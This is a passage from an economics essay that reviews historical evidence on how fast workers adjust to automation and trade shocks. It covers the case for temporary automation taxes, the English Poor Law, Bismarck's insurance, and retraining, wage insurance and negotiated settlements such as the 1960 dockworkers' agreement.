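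If routine workers left disrupted jobs at 2.7 per cent a year, half would still be in them after 26 years. In the industries facing Chinese competition, where the rate is 1.8 per cent, it would take 38 years for half to leave. Lehr and Restrepo also assume that about 2 per cent of workers retire each year and that their successors start in undisrupted jobs. Retirement therefore reduces the number of workers in disrupted jobs nearly as much as moving does for routine workers, and slightly more in the industries facing Chinese competition. The number of British handloom weavers fell by about 9 per cent a year after 1831, about twice the combined rate for routine workers. The comparison is rough because the estimate for routine workers is based on pay, so those who change jobs without earning more are hardly counted as having moved.

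In the model, workers in the disrupted jobs lost 12 per cent of their income between 1985 and 2000 and did not recover until 2025. Their income was below its 1985 level for about forty years, as long as the average worker's pay stagnated in early industrial Britain.

### Why a tax on machines differs from slower invention

Lehr and Restrepo think a government should have taxed automation temporarily, at 7.5 to 10 per cent from 1985 to 1995 and at falling rates afterwards. In the version that phases the tax out fastest, the rate reaches 1 per cent by 2020. Without the tax, workers in disrupted jobs lose the equivalent of 1 to 3 per cent of their consumption for life. With it, they gain slightly, and everyone else's gain of 8 per cent shrinks by 1 to 2 percentage points.

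If workers can save, the best policy is to keep the new machines out almost entirely for about five years. A government could get the same result by announcing the technology in advance and letting firms use it only later, which would give workers time to save and look for other work.

Lehr and Restrepo find that slower technical progress would have left people worse off on average. When they halve the speed at which the technology improves, the average loss is equivalent to 0.42 per cent of consumption for automation and 0.05 per cent for Chinese imports. People are worse off even if the government never taxes either.

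Both findings can hold because a tax raises money and slower progress does not. Suppose a worker earns $100 for a batch of work, and a new machine can do it for $80. Employers will now pay the worker only $80. A 10 per cent tax raises the cost of using the machine to $88, so the worker's pay rises to $88, and the government can give the public the $8 it collects on every batch that machines do. Now suppose there is no tax, but the machine costs $88 to run because engineers have improved it more slowly. The worker again earns $88, but the extra $8 is used up on steel and electricity, so there is no revenue to give to the public.

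The tax causes some waste because people buy less at the higher price. If machines would have done 1,000 batches and now do 950, the country loses 50 batches that were each worth at most $8 more than they cost, so the waste is at most $400. Slower progress causes the same loss and also uses up $7,600 of extra resources on the other 950 batches. Once a government has the right tax in place, faster invention always helps in this model, because the government can use the tax to imitate a slower path.

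This result is compatible with Levy Yeyati's, because his *k* measures adoption, and a tax on machines slows adoption but not invention. Lehr and Restrepo's reallocation rate also doesn't fall when many workers are moving at once. They say that crowding in retraining would be an important further reason to go slowly, but they leave it out. They therefore probably underestimate the harm from speed and overstate the case against slowing invention.

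The case for the tax also assumes that the government cannot tell which workers machines have harmed. If it could, paying those workers directly would be better, since it would not discourage anyone from using machines. In practice, distinguishing them from workers who lost their jobs for other reasons is slow and expensive, and a tax on machines helps them without requiring the government to identify them.

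### Workers who cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's tax reduces output slightly to share the gains more fairly. Beraja and Zorzi (2025) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing automation can be worthwhile even for a government that does not care about fairness, because displaced workers struggle to borrow.

A clerk loses her job to a machine. She expects to earn well again in five years, once she has found and learned new work, and would like to borrow against that income, but no bank will lend to her. Her employer weighs the cost of the machine today against profits in later years, using an interest rate set by people who have savings. At 5 per cent, $100 in five years is worth $78 today to a saver, but it may be worth less than half that to the clerk, whose income has halved for now. The firm therefore buys machines whose benefits come too late to be much use to the workers they replace.

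In this model, the best policy taxes automation while displaced workers are moving to new jobs and stops once they have moved. In their 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a government concerned only with efficiency should at least halve the speed of automation. The gain would be worth about 4 per cent of consumption, or about 6 per cent if the government also cares about equality. Giving each displaced worker $10,000 instead would achieve less, because it is too little to support them through the middle years of the transition. The gains from slowing automation are large compared with most estimates in this literature, and they depend on governments being unable to lend or give displaced workers enough to live on.

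Other economists are less keen on taxing machines. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer find in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (2025) that the best policy for workers is lower taxes on capital during the transition, presumably because more investment eventually raises their pay. But workers gain only 0.7 per cent from this, while business owners gain 21.6 per cent. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds an optimal robot tax of zero in its main case, but it compares only the final states of the economy, after everyone has adjusted. Lehr and Restrepo's tax also eventually falls to zero, so the two results do not conflict.

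Szkróbka (2026) and two co-authors suggest starting to tax AI when people in office and professional jobs begin to consider manual work, since that is a practical sign that AI has become a close substitute for those workers.

### The telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began replacing local operators with switches that responded to a rotary dial. Preparing each city's exchange took two to three years, but the changeover took only a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the changeover in each city. They focused on places with up to 100,000 people, where any changeover usually happened all at once.

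The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent straight after the switch. The women were hard to trace afterwards because most changed their names when they married, and censuses recorded only the new name. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not yet switched, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

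Operators who were over 25 at the start were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs. The effect on younger operators' chances of working was smaller and less certain. Girls who would have become operators a few years later found other work, mostly as typists and secretaries or in restaurants, and as many of them had jobs as before. Their pay did not visibly fall either, although the data are too limited to rule out a drop of up to 10 per cent.

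High turnover probably reduced the harm. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year anyway. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring three years before the switch would have lost 78 per cent of its operators by then, about as many as it needed to lose. The women who had made a career of the job stayed, and they suffered most.

AT&T also converted cities to dial telephones at different times. Only about a third of its telephones had dials by 1930, and the last exchanges did not switch until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in a separate study that AT&T had built nearly everything else it did around the operators, so it could not replace them until it had reorganised the rest. Of 78 displaced operators the Department of Labor surveyed in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, some in other cities. Displaced workers would have fewer places to go if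 a technology reached every city at once.

The harm also depended on the state of the economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch because few other employers were hiring. A sudden loss of 2 per cent of young women's jobs did considerably more lasting damage to the next generation in shrinking towns than in growing ones, where it did little.

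The small cities that switched usually did so all at once, so the results show who was harmed by a sudden change but not how the operators would have fared under a gradual one.

### Chinese imports and American workers

Competition from China grew very quickly after 2000, and it provides the best evidence on what a large, fast shock does to individual careers. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues used social security records to follow people who worked in manufacturing in 1991. Those whose industries later faced the most Chinese competition earned less in total between 1992 and 2007 and were more likely to end up on disability benefits. The average exposed worker lost about half a year's pay over those sixteen years.

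The average does not show how much the shock's effects differed between workers, from a minor disruption to a lasting setback. Well-paid people often changed employers with little loss of earnings, while Autor and colleagues found that low-paid people could not.

The exposed areas recovered better than their factory workers did. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found in *Places versus People* that total employment in these areas more than fully recovered after 2010. Almost all of the recovery came from young adults and from immigrants taking their first American jobs. Most of the former factory workers kept working but did not regain their old earnings, and few moved away. Even after the recovery, the share of local people in work stayed lower than before, because the population had grown too.

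*Places versus People* (2026), an updated version of the study, cites research showing that exposed workers in Finland, Germany and Britain also had slower earnings growth. Those countries have more generous welfare states than the United States, so the losses are unlikely to be due to American policy alone.

These findings count against Levy Yeyati's model of how transitions harm workers. In his model, displaced workers either find new work or leave the workforce for good, and the harm comes from those who leave. Most of the Americans hit by Chinese competition fit neither group neatly. They kept working for less pay, which is closer to what Lehr and Restrepo assume. The rise in disability claims shows that some did leave permanently, as in Levy Yeyati's model, but such exits probably explain only part of the loss.

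In both the computer era and the years of Chinese competition, young people did most of the adjusting, which took them about twenty years. A change that finishes in five years therefore falls mainly on people who are already at work and have little chance to avoid it. The studies support this conclusion more firmly than any other about speed.

### Colombia opens its borders

Colombia is a rare case in which a government chose the speed of a transition. President César Gaviria's government cut the average tariff on manufactured imports from 40 per cent in 1990 to about 13 per cent by 1992. Imports rose from 10 per cent of national income in 1989 to 15 per cent in 1993, and pay fell in the industries that lost protection. An earlier study that Lehr and Restrepo use found that each 10-percentage-point cut in an industry's tariff lowered its workers' pay by about 1 per cent relative to other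 industries.

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that Colombian workers moved out of the affected industries at about 3 per cent a year, a rate similar to that of American workers. They calculate that the government should have cut tariffs sharply at once but kept about a quarter of the original protection until 2000. The fast reform would have been right only if 20 per cent of workers had been able to move each year.

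The gains from going more slowly are modest, though. The reform made most workers 2.4 per cent better off, but workers in the exposed industries, who were 3.4 per cent of the total, became 10 to 12 per cent worse off. A gradual version would have reduced the exposed workers' losses by 1 to 2 percentage points and everyone else's gains by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Because the others were so numerous, their small losses add up to more than the exposed workers' gains. The case for gradualism in Colombia therefore depends on giving more weight to losses suffered by people who have already lost a lot. Many people would accept that, but it is a judgement about fairness that the data cannot settle.

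Gaviria's government had planned a gradual opening, but sped it up because it feared that firms would not reorganise if they doubted the reform would last, and that a change in the political climate would stop it halfway. Lehr and Restrepo assume in their calculation that a government can announce a schedule of falling tariffs and keep to it for decades. A tax on machines that falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent over thirty years would face the same difficulty, since the firms that pay it would lobby to end it early and the workers it protects would lobby to keep it.

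## Did income support keep the peace?

A government that cannot slow a technological transition can still support the people the transition harms. England did so throughout its early industrialisation, under a system of local relief that historians call the Old Poor Law, which Parliament set up in 1601 and replaced in 1834. Because relief varied widely from place to place and Parliament then cut it suddenly, researchers can compare generous places with less generous ones, and the same places before and after the cut.

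### How the Old Poor Law worked

Monasteries and religious guilds had helped the poor of medieval England, but the Crown closed them between 1536 and 1549, while a growing population was driving up food prices. The 1601 Act required each parish to tax local property to support its own poor. According to the economic historian George Boyer, parish officers had to put able-bodied adults to work, apprentice poor children and give money to people who could not work.

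By the early nineteenth century most relief was a weekly payment to people living at home. Clark and Page (2008), in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, give the example of Todenham in Gloucestershire, where the parish set a family's weekly needs at 1s. 3d. for each person plus 2s. 6d. for the married couple. A couple with four children therefore needed 10 shillings, and if the father earned 8, the parish added 2. About 9 per cent of England's population received relief at some point in each year from 1813 to 1815. Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish*, put the cost at 1.7 per cent of national income in 1803. In the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per head on its poor as France did.

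Some people at the time hoped relief would make new machines easier to accept. Sir Frederick Eden, who published a survey of the English poor in 1797, reported complaints that a wool-spinner using machines could do ten times as much work as before. He thought the country should keep the machines, because they made it richer, and use poor relief to soften the harm to people the machines put out of work.

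### Relief and food riots before 1800

Greif and Iyigun tested whether relief reduced unrest in 39 English counties. They compared local relief spending in six years between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in the years that followed each one. For example, they compared relief in 1750 with riots from 1751 to 1775. They also accounted for each county's population, wealth, earlier riots and share of people working outside farming.

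Until the early nineteenth century, counties that gave more relief had fewer food riots. Counties raised an average of about seven and a half shillings per person a year for relief, and an extra six shillings was associated with roughly half as many riots. Relief seems to have prevented riots from breaking out at all, since it made little difference to how many riots a county had once there was at least one.

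The evidence has several weaknesses. When Greif and Iyigun allow for nationwide changes in each period, the link is no longer statistically significant over the full span to 1830. It is significant again when they leave out the years after 1815, strongly in some versions of the calculation and weakly in others. For most years they know only how much each county raised in local taxes, some of which paid for things other than income support. They also have no figures for charities or friendly societies, the mutual insurance clubs to which about 40 per cent of households belonged in 1801.

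Relief and riots also affect each other. Parishes tended to spend more when harvests failed and riots threatened, which would make relief look less effective than it was. To get around this, Greif and Iyigun used two instruments, a county's population loss in the Black Death and its amount of usable land, but both predict relief only weakly. Their estimates also show that among counties that gave the same relief, those with more usable land had more riots, so land probably affected riots in ways other than through relief.

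Relief did not calm every kind of protest. Counties that gave more relief had more disputes over land and enclosure. A weekly payment could help a family buy bread, but it did not restore their access to the common land where they had grazed a cow.

### Why the effect faded

After 1815 the pattern reversed, and counties that gave more relief had more food riots. Greif and Iyigun blame population growth. By their estimates, an extra six shillings of relief per person lowered a county's population growth by 0.3 percentage points a year in 1700, perhaps because people who could count on relief had less need for children to support them. By 1815 the same amount raised growth by 0.4 points. More people then competed for work, and wages fell. The economist Thomas Malthus made much the same argument at the time, warning that child allowances encouraged the poor to marry early. But *Malthus and the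 poor law* (2020), by the historians Wrigley and Smith, finds from marriage records that he was mistaken.

The places that needed the most relief after 1815 were also the most likely to riot, which makes it hard to tell how relief affected unrest. In the grain-growing South East, where farm work was scarce in winter and the Swing riots began, the most rural parishes spent £1.18 a head on relief in 1829–33, against £0.65 in the South West. In *Welfare Cuts and Crime*, Melander and Miotto (2023) find that counties with more relief had more charges for malicious damage, but in their main method the link disappears when they leave out the Swing years or the attacks on threshing machines. High relief in those counties was probably a sign of distress, so the link is not proof that relief caused disorder.

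Relief may also have stopped adding much to labourers' incomes. Boyer argues that grain farmers laid men off in winter because the parish would keep them, and that other taxpayers, such as householders, bore part of the cost. If a farmer pays 8 shillings because he knows the parish will add 2, the labourer has the same income as if the farmer had paid the full 10. Such a parish spends a lot on relief, but its labourers are no better off than those in a parish that spends nothing.

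The records are not enough to determine how much each of these mattered. Distress and wage subsidies seem the better explanations, since neither depends on the disputed claim that relief raised the birth rate.

### What happened when Parliament cut relief

In 1834 the Poor Law Amendment Act created the New Poor Law. Able-bodied people who wanted help had to enter a workhouse, where officials deliberately kept conditions worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. Parishes lost control of relief to larger districts called unions.

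The Act cut payments far more in some places than in others. In Clark and Page's sample, parishes that had spent more than £0.60 a head cut their payments from £1.07 to £0.68, while the others cut theirs only from £0.42 to £0.40. Researchers can compare how crime, deaths and rents changed in places with deep cuts and places with shallow ones. This removes the effect of anything that hit the whole country equally, such as a bad harvest. The method assumes that without the Act these outcomes would have changed equally in both groups.

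Melander and Miotto used the Act to study crime in 52 English and Welsh counties between 1820 and 1842. Before the Act, crime had followed similar trends in high-spending and low-spending counties. Afterwards, crime rose more where spending fell more. They estimate that the cuts caused about 2,700 extra charges a year for non-violent property crimes, mainly theft and poaching, a rise of 17 per cent. Robbery and burglary did not increase.

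The timing of the thefts suggests that need drove them. The effect was about twice as strong outside the summer months, when farm labourers were often out of work, and stronger still in years of low wages or high food prices. Theft charges against domestic servants, who did not normally receive relief, stayed the same. This is also some evidence that stealing itself rose, since the records count only charges, and stricter magistrates would presumably have charged more servants too. The increase began to fade after about five years, possibly because spending recovered a little and the courts had imprisoned many offenders or transported them overseas.

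The cut also seems to have increased child deaths. Green, Mesevage and colleagues, in *The New Poor Law and the health of the population of England* (2023), found that a 10 per cent fall in relief spending was associated with a rise of 1.5 to 2 per cent in early childhood deaths in rural areas. They estimate that the Act raised death rates between the ages of one and four by 8 to 10 per cent and lowered rural life expectancy at birth by 2 to 4 per cent. King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025) reports that the research covered more than 7,700 rural parishes, and that the main cause was probably the loss of allowances that had risen with family size and the price of bread.

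The size of the effect depends on how deep the cuts were. *The tragedy of the repeated history in Britain of austerity causing mortality*, an article for general readers by the same researchers (Szreter, Mooney and colleagues), says that payments to the poorest half of the population fell by 47 per cent between 1834 and 1838. Clark and Page's figures for the South East show a fall of about a third. If deaths rose in the same proportion to the cuts, that would mean 5 to 7 per cent more early childhood deaths. Scarlet fever may also have become deadlier in these decades, but this would distort the comparison only if the disease struck hardest in the places with the deepest cuts.

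### The missing economic gains

The reformers of 1834 expected the cut to make the countryside richer. They believed that relief made labourers idle, kept them in villages without work and discouraged landowners from improving land, since better land paid more tax. Clark and Page tested this with land rents. If relief only moved money from landowners to the poor, each £1 cut from it should have raised rents by £1. If relief also wasted labour and discouraged investment, rents should have risen by more.

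Clark and Page compared rents before the reform with rents in 1842 in 2,207 rural parishes. In their preferred estimate, which allows for differences between counties, each £1 cut in poor relief raised rents by only £0.25, with a margin of error from a fall of £0.39 to a rise of £0.89. A simpler estimate gives about £1. Neither supports the reformers, and the version published in 2019 also finds no evidence of the costs the reformers complained of.

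Clark and Page think rents rose so little because farmers had to pay higher wages once the parish stopped topping them up. If so, labourers as a group lost little, which makes the rise in theft and child deaths hard to explain. The money probably went to different people. Suppose a parish stops paying 4 shillings a week to each of five fathers with large families, and farmers raise the wages of all twenty of their men, including those five, by a shilling a week. The labourers as a group lose nothing, but each of the five families is 3 shillings a week worse off. Clark and Page inferred the rise in wages from rents and did not observe it, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it would reconcile their results with those on crime and mortality.

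### Bismarck's insurance and the socialists

Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced new support with the stated aim of weakening the socialists. His government had banned most activities of the socialist party and the trade unions in 1878, with little success. A law of 1883 made health insurance compulsory for industrial workers, who paid two-thirds of the contributions while employers paid the rest. It covered doctors, medicine and up to 13 weeks of sick pay at no less than half the local wage. Accident insurance followed in 1884 and old-age pensions in 1889.

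The insurance saved lives. Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung (2019), in *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline*, compared death rates in Prussia, the largest German state, from 1877 to 1900 among blue-collar workers and public servants, whose access to doctors the law did not change. The two groups' death rates had moved together before the reform. Afterwards, the insurance lowered blue-collar death rates by 6 to 11 per cent, which was between a quarter and a half of the total decline in those rates. Changes of occupation may have distorted this comparison, so they also compared counties by their share of blue-collar workers before the reform. By that method, the insurance accounts for about a sixth of the fall in all deaths up to 1904.

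Sick pay, the main benefit, had little to do with the fall in deaths. Deaths fell where insurance funds spent more on doctors, and much of the drop was in airborne infections such as tuberculosis, for which there was no cure. Bauernschuster and colleagues conclude that doctors taught poor families how to avoid infection. Their results are therefore better evidence for the benefits of medical care than for those of replacing lost wages.

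Bismarck's health insurance law failed to win voters from the socialists. About 35 per cent of blue-collar workers already had health insurance through their firms or trades, so the law changed a lot in some constituencies and very little in others. Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, used this variation to study seven elections between 1874 and 1890, and found that the socialists gained more votes where more workers became newly insured. In the first election after the reform, a typical difference in new coverage between constituencies accounts for about 80 per cent of the party's average gain. The parties that supported Bismarck tended to lose votes.

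Kersting argues that voters credited the socialists for Bismarck's reforms. Bismarck had admitted in parliament that fear of social democracy motivated the reforms, and the socialists quoted him in their campaigns. Wages and jobs did not grow faster in the more affected areas, so neither greater prosperity nor a stronger bargaining position seems to explain the votes.

Even so, the insurance may have made revolution less likely. The socialist party moved towards reform in these years, and its gains were no larger where people subscribed to the illegal newspaper of its radical wing. Kersting calls the evidence for this shift suggestive. The party had voted against all three insurance laws, but *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008) reports that by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held posts in insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies. People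 who help to run an institution have something to lose if it collapses. But police repression and the chance to win seats in parliament could also have moderated the party, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the insurance.

### Relief and budget cuts after 1919

During the Great Depression, governments in the United States greatly expanded relief under President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, whereas England had restricted it in 1834. Price Fishback, Ryan Johnson and Shawn Kantor studied large American cities in the 1930s and concluded in 2010 that higher relief spending lowered property crime. Much of this relief was pay for public work, such as building roads, so it may have reduced theft partly by keeping people busy, which would limit what the study shows about cash alone.

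Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth examined budget cuts in Europe between 1919 and 2008. Riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions were all more common when governments reduced spending. The researchers found that economic slumps did not explain the pattern. But their figures cover all public spending, including salaries and building projects, so they do not isolate the effect of income support. A government in a debt crisis may also have lost people's trust before it cuts anything, which could explain some of the unrest.

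In Germany, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning raised taxes and cut spending as unemployment soared after 1930. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and three co-authors compared German districts over the four elections from 1930 to 1933 and found that the Nazis did better, and death rates were higher, where this austerity was harsher. Because those districts may have differed in other ways, the researchers compared neighbouring districts on either side of state borders, where policy differed but the local economy was similar. Budget cuts also hurt people who still had jobs, such as civil servants, and so could have widened support for the Nazis beyond the unemployed.

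### Giving support and taking it away

Evidence about cuts does not automatically apply to new benefits. Evidence on cuts and evidence on expansions agree about property crime, since theft rose when England cut relief and fell when American cities expanded it. They differ on politics, where budget cuts were associated with riots and votes for extremists, but Bismarck's new insurance did not win loyalty.

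There are good reasons to expect such a difference. A family that relies on an allowance may go hungry within a week of losing it, and it knows whom to blame. A new benefit helps more gradually, and voters may credit the opposition for it. Temporary payments carry a particular risk because ending them is a cut. Greif and Iyigun studied a third situation, a system that had existed for generations and gave people a legal right to help. The calm they found may have depended on people trusting that help would come, and a government cannot build that trust quickly.

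Relief did much less to help people find new work. The reformers of 1834 hoped that cutting it would push labourers towards the growing towns. Clark and Page studied 6,948 rural parishes and found that those with deeper cuts lost hardly any more people than the others. By their best estimate, a cut of twice the average size would have lowered a parish's population by only 0.7 per cent over ten years. Evidently, relief had not been keeping most labourers in their villages.

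Money can feed a displaced worker's children, but it does not teach anyone another trade. The same would be true of the cash payments that some people propose for those who lose their jobs to AI. The 1601 Act did tell parishes to apprentice poor children, but it offered adults only work or money.

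## Did retraining, job guarantees and negotiated change help displaced workers?

From 1962 to 2022 the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. It paid for their training and extended their unemployment benefit while they studied. It was a long trial of what a government might offer people who lose their jobs to AI.

### A programme that reached few people

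Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, traces the programme to President Kennedy's promise to help workers hurt by lower tariffs, which he made to win support for the tariff cuts. The 1962 law offered up to 75 per cent of a worker's old wage for a year. But applicants had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and the commission that judged the claims was so strict that it rejected the first 26. The first approvals came in November 1969.

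Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982, under President Reagan. Trade unionists called the programme "burial insurance".

The programme remained small even when Chinese competition was destroying factory jobs fastest. Autor and his co-workers estimate that this competition eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 began training each year. However good the training was, it reached too few people to have done much for American factory workers as a group.

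### Did the training pay off?

*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarises the official study of people who took part. The research firm Mathematica drew participants from 26 randomly chosen states and matched them with similar unemployed people who were not eligible. For the first two years the participants did much worse, mostly because they were in class rather than at work. By the fourth year they were working either as many weeks as the comparison group or about three weeks more, and earning either the same or $3,300 less. Their total income over the four years was lower, even including benefits. Leibenluft reports that the study estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant.

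The results are ranges because the researchers used two comparison groups. The first included all kinds of unemployment claimants, many of whom probably found work quickly and never needed training, so the programme looks bad by comparison. The second included only people who had used up their unemployment benefit, which usually lasts 26 weeks. That group leaves out everyone who found work sooner, so it probably makes the programme look too good.

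A deeper problem with matching is that records do not show everything that affects a person's prospects. Suppose two machinists of the same age and pay lose their jobs on the same day. One has a cousin who is hiring, and the other has no offers and enrols in a course. The two men look identical in the records, but the one who enrolled would have earned less than the other with or without the training.

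*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) compares similar workers whose applications for help went to different officials at the Department of Labor. The officials decided whether imports had caused each layoff, and some approved far more applications from the same industry than others did. Files were assigned to officials almost at random, so similar workers could get different decisions for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers through 20 years of records. Those who got help gave up about $10,000 in pay while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

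The yearly gains had disappeared by the tenth year. They faded only in states where courses were short, which suggests that brief vocational training taught skills that soon went out of date. Hyman estimates the return on the money at 0 to 9.1 per cent a year, and considers this cautious.

The two studies also covered different periods. The participants in the official evaluation had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished their courses during the Great Recession, when few firms were hiring. The comparison group had mostly returned to work before the slump. The evaluation also followed participants for only four years, too short to show much of the benefit of a course that could last two. D'Amico and Schochet acknowledge both problems. They calculate that the programme would have paid off for participants only if they earned at least $757 to $2,124 a year more than the comparison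 group from the fifth year until retirement. Hyman's results make such a lasting gain unlikely after short courses, but they show a larger temporary one.

Hyman's method is more convincing because chance assignment gives a better comparison group than matching. Its main limit is that it measures the effect only on borderline cases, where approval depended on how strict the official was. Workers with an obvious claim may have gained more or less.

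In counties with high unemployment, the workers who got help were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry. The effect on moving is notable because few of the factory workers hit by Chinese competition moved away. Retraining seems to have worked partly by helping people move to places with jobs.

The programme may also have reduced political backlash a little. Leibenluft cites a study of the 2004 election by Yotam Margalit, which found that voters punished the party in power more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was stronger where officials had refused more applications for help. In 2016, counties where officials had approved a larger share of applications gave Donald Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote. Refusals may have angered people who thought the government had promised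 to help them.

### Topping up a lower wage

D'Amico and Schochet found that older participants gained less from the programme than younger ones. From 2002 the government offered workers aged 50 and over an alternative called wage insurance, which topped up their pay if they took a worse-paid job. It covered half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. A worker who had earned $50,000 and accepted a job at $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

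*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit to compare people just under 50 with people just over it, who are similar in most other ways. However, disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, and they draw some people out of work. The paper measures that effect among workers whose applications the government had refused, who could get disability benefits but not wage insurance, and subtracts it.

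Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, though the difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than people just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, also found higher employment in the short run.

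Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Eligible people spent nearly four months less out of work over the four years. The subsidy gave them a reason to accept lower-paid jobs, yet their new wages were no lower than those of ineligible people, perhaps because they avoided the worse offers employers make to people who have been unemployed for a long time. Unlike retraining, wage insurance did not lead more people to change industry or move. The researchers calculated that it paid for itself, because extra taxes and savings on unemployment benefit exceeded the cost of the subsidies.

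That last result comes from a small scheme, for which fewer than 0.3 per cent of Americans newly claiming unemployment benefit were eligible, and it may not hold for a large one. If ten people are looking for work and there are eight vacancies, a subsidy for one of them may help that person get a job sooner, possibly at another's expense. If all ten have the subsidy, there are still only eight vacancies, unless firms create more because people will accept lower pay.

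The detailed rules also matter. Canada tested a similar scheme that required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and Germany made workers apply before starting the new job. Few people took part in either, and neither produced clear gains. In the American scheme, more than 40 per cent of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks to find them.

### The dockworkers' bargain

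Some workers negotiated before the machines arrived. Since the 1930s the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, which represented dockworkers on the US Pacific coast, had built up rules that limited the weight of each load and set how many men had to handle it. It gave up most of these rules in October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. In return, employers would add $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million they had already put into a fund for retirement benefits and guaranteed weekly pay.

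The guarantee applied if new methods cut a man's hours, but not if trade declined. If the fund ran short, the payments would shrink in proportion. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day. Only men who were "fully registered" at the time could benefit.

Employers had good reason to settle with workers. According to the Journal of Commerce's *East is West, West is East*, container shipping ties up so much capital that operators would accept expensive settlements to avoid a strike. Machines also saved a great deal of labour. Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation* describes six men unloading 7,000 tons of dried coconut in nine days, a job that had once taken 18 men two weeks.

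The dockworkers mostly kept their jobs. *Automation and San Francisco Class "B" Longshoremen* (Lim, 2015) reports that output per hour rose by 40 per cent between 1961 and 1966, while the cargo passing through the ports rose from 18 to 31 million tons. The rise in productivity alone would have cut hours of work by 29 per cent, but because cargo grew by 72 per cent, hours rose by about 23 per cent. Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director, who had helped to negotiate the agreement, later said that rising trade and the slow spread of containers, rather than the agreement, had preserved the jobs. His view is persuasive because he had good reason to defend the deal.

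Not everyone on the docks benefited. In 1959 the San Francisco port hired 743 "Class B" men, about 60 per cent of them young and black, to handle the work during the change. They took the jobs that fully registered men left unfilled. They could not join the union but had to be available for work on at least 70 per cent of days. They did most of the heavy work in the ships' holds, where the loss of the old rules mattered most. In 1963 the port struck 82 of them off the register, and they fought for eighteen years to get their jobs back. Lim sympathises with these men and argues that the early gains in output came from heavier loads and smaller gangs, not from new machines.

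Conflict over containers also returned. The dockworkers struck for a total of 134 days from July 1971, partly because employers were giving the work of packing containers to other people. The settlement guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week and Class B men 18 hours (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Wage Chronology*, 1974). A contract the next year let employers cut the workforce only as men retired or left. The 1960 agreement had kept the peace for about a decade, but employers had to negotiate again when containers threatened more of the work.

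### Austria's Steel Foundation

Austria's state-owned steel firms cut their workforce by 23 per cent between 1986 and 1988. Their workers were used to jobs for life, and many lived in towns with few other employers. In 1987 managers and workers' representatives set up a foundation to retrain those who had to leave. *Evaluating an Innovative Redundancy-Retraining Project* (Winter-Ebmer, 2001) describes how all the parties shared the cost. The firms paid a grant and lent trainers and workshops. The remaining workers gave up 0.75 per cent of their pay, later 0.25 per cent. Trainees deposited half their redundancy money with the foundation, which kept the interest. The government extended unemployment benefit for trainees from a maximum of one year to three, and later four.

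Trainees began with six weeks of counselling and had to present a detailed career plan to the group and to officials at the end. Nearly half then learned a trade, and 29 per cent went into formal education, sometimes at university. A few started businesses, and 44 of the 108 begun by 1998 succeeded.

Winter-Ebmer compared the trainees with other workers who had lost jobs at the same firms, using a statistical method to allow for the possibility that more able or determined workers were more likely to join. The trainees' wages grew considerably faster for at least five years after leaving, and they were employed more. In the 2006 version of the study, Winter-Ebmer attributes the success to the shared financing, which gave everyone a stake in the result, and to the mix of counselling, help with finding work and recognised certificates.

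The Austrian courses were much longer than most American ones, so the results fit Hyman's finding that gains faded where training was short. But only a small percentage of the displaced workers joined, even though they stood to gain from it, and more than half of those who did were 30 or younger. Older steelworkers mostly had to rely on early retirement and longer unemployment benefits, so the foundation's results are weak evidence of what retraining could have done for them.

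### Factory laws, unions and high schools

Three broader reforms are often credited with making industrial life bearable. They did much good, but most of it came too late for the people the first machines displaced.

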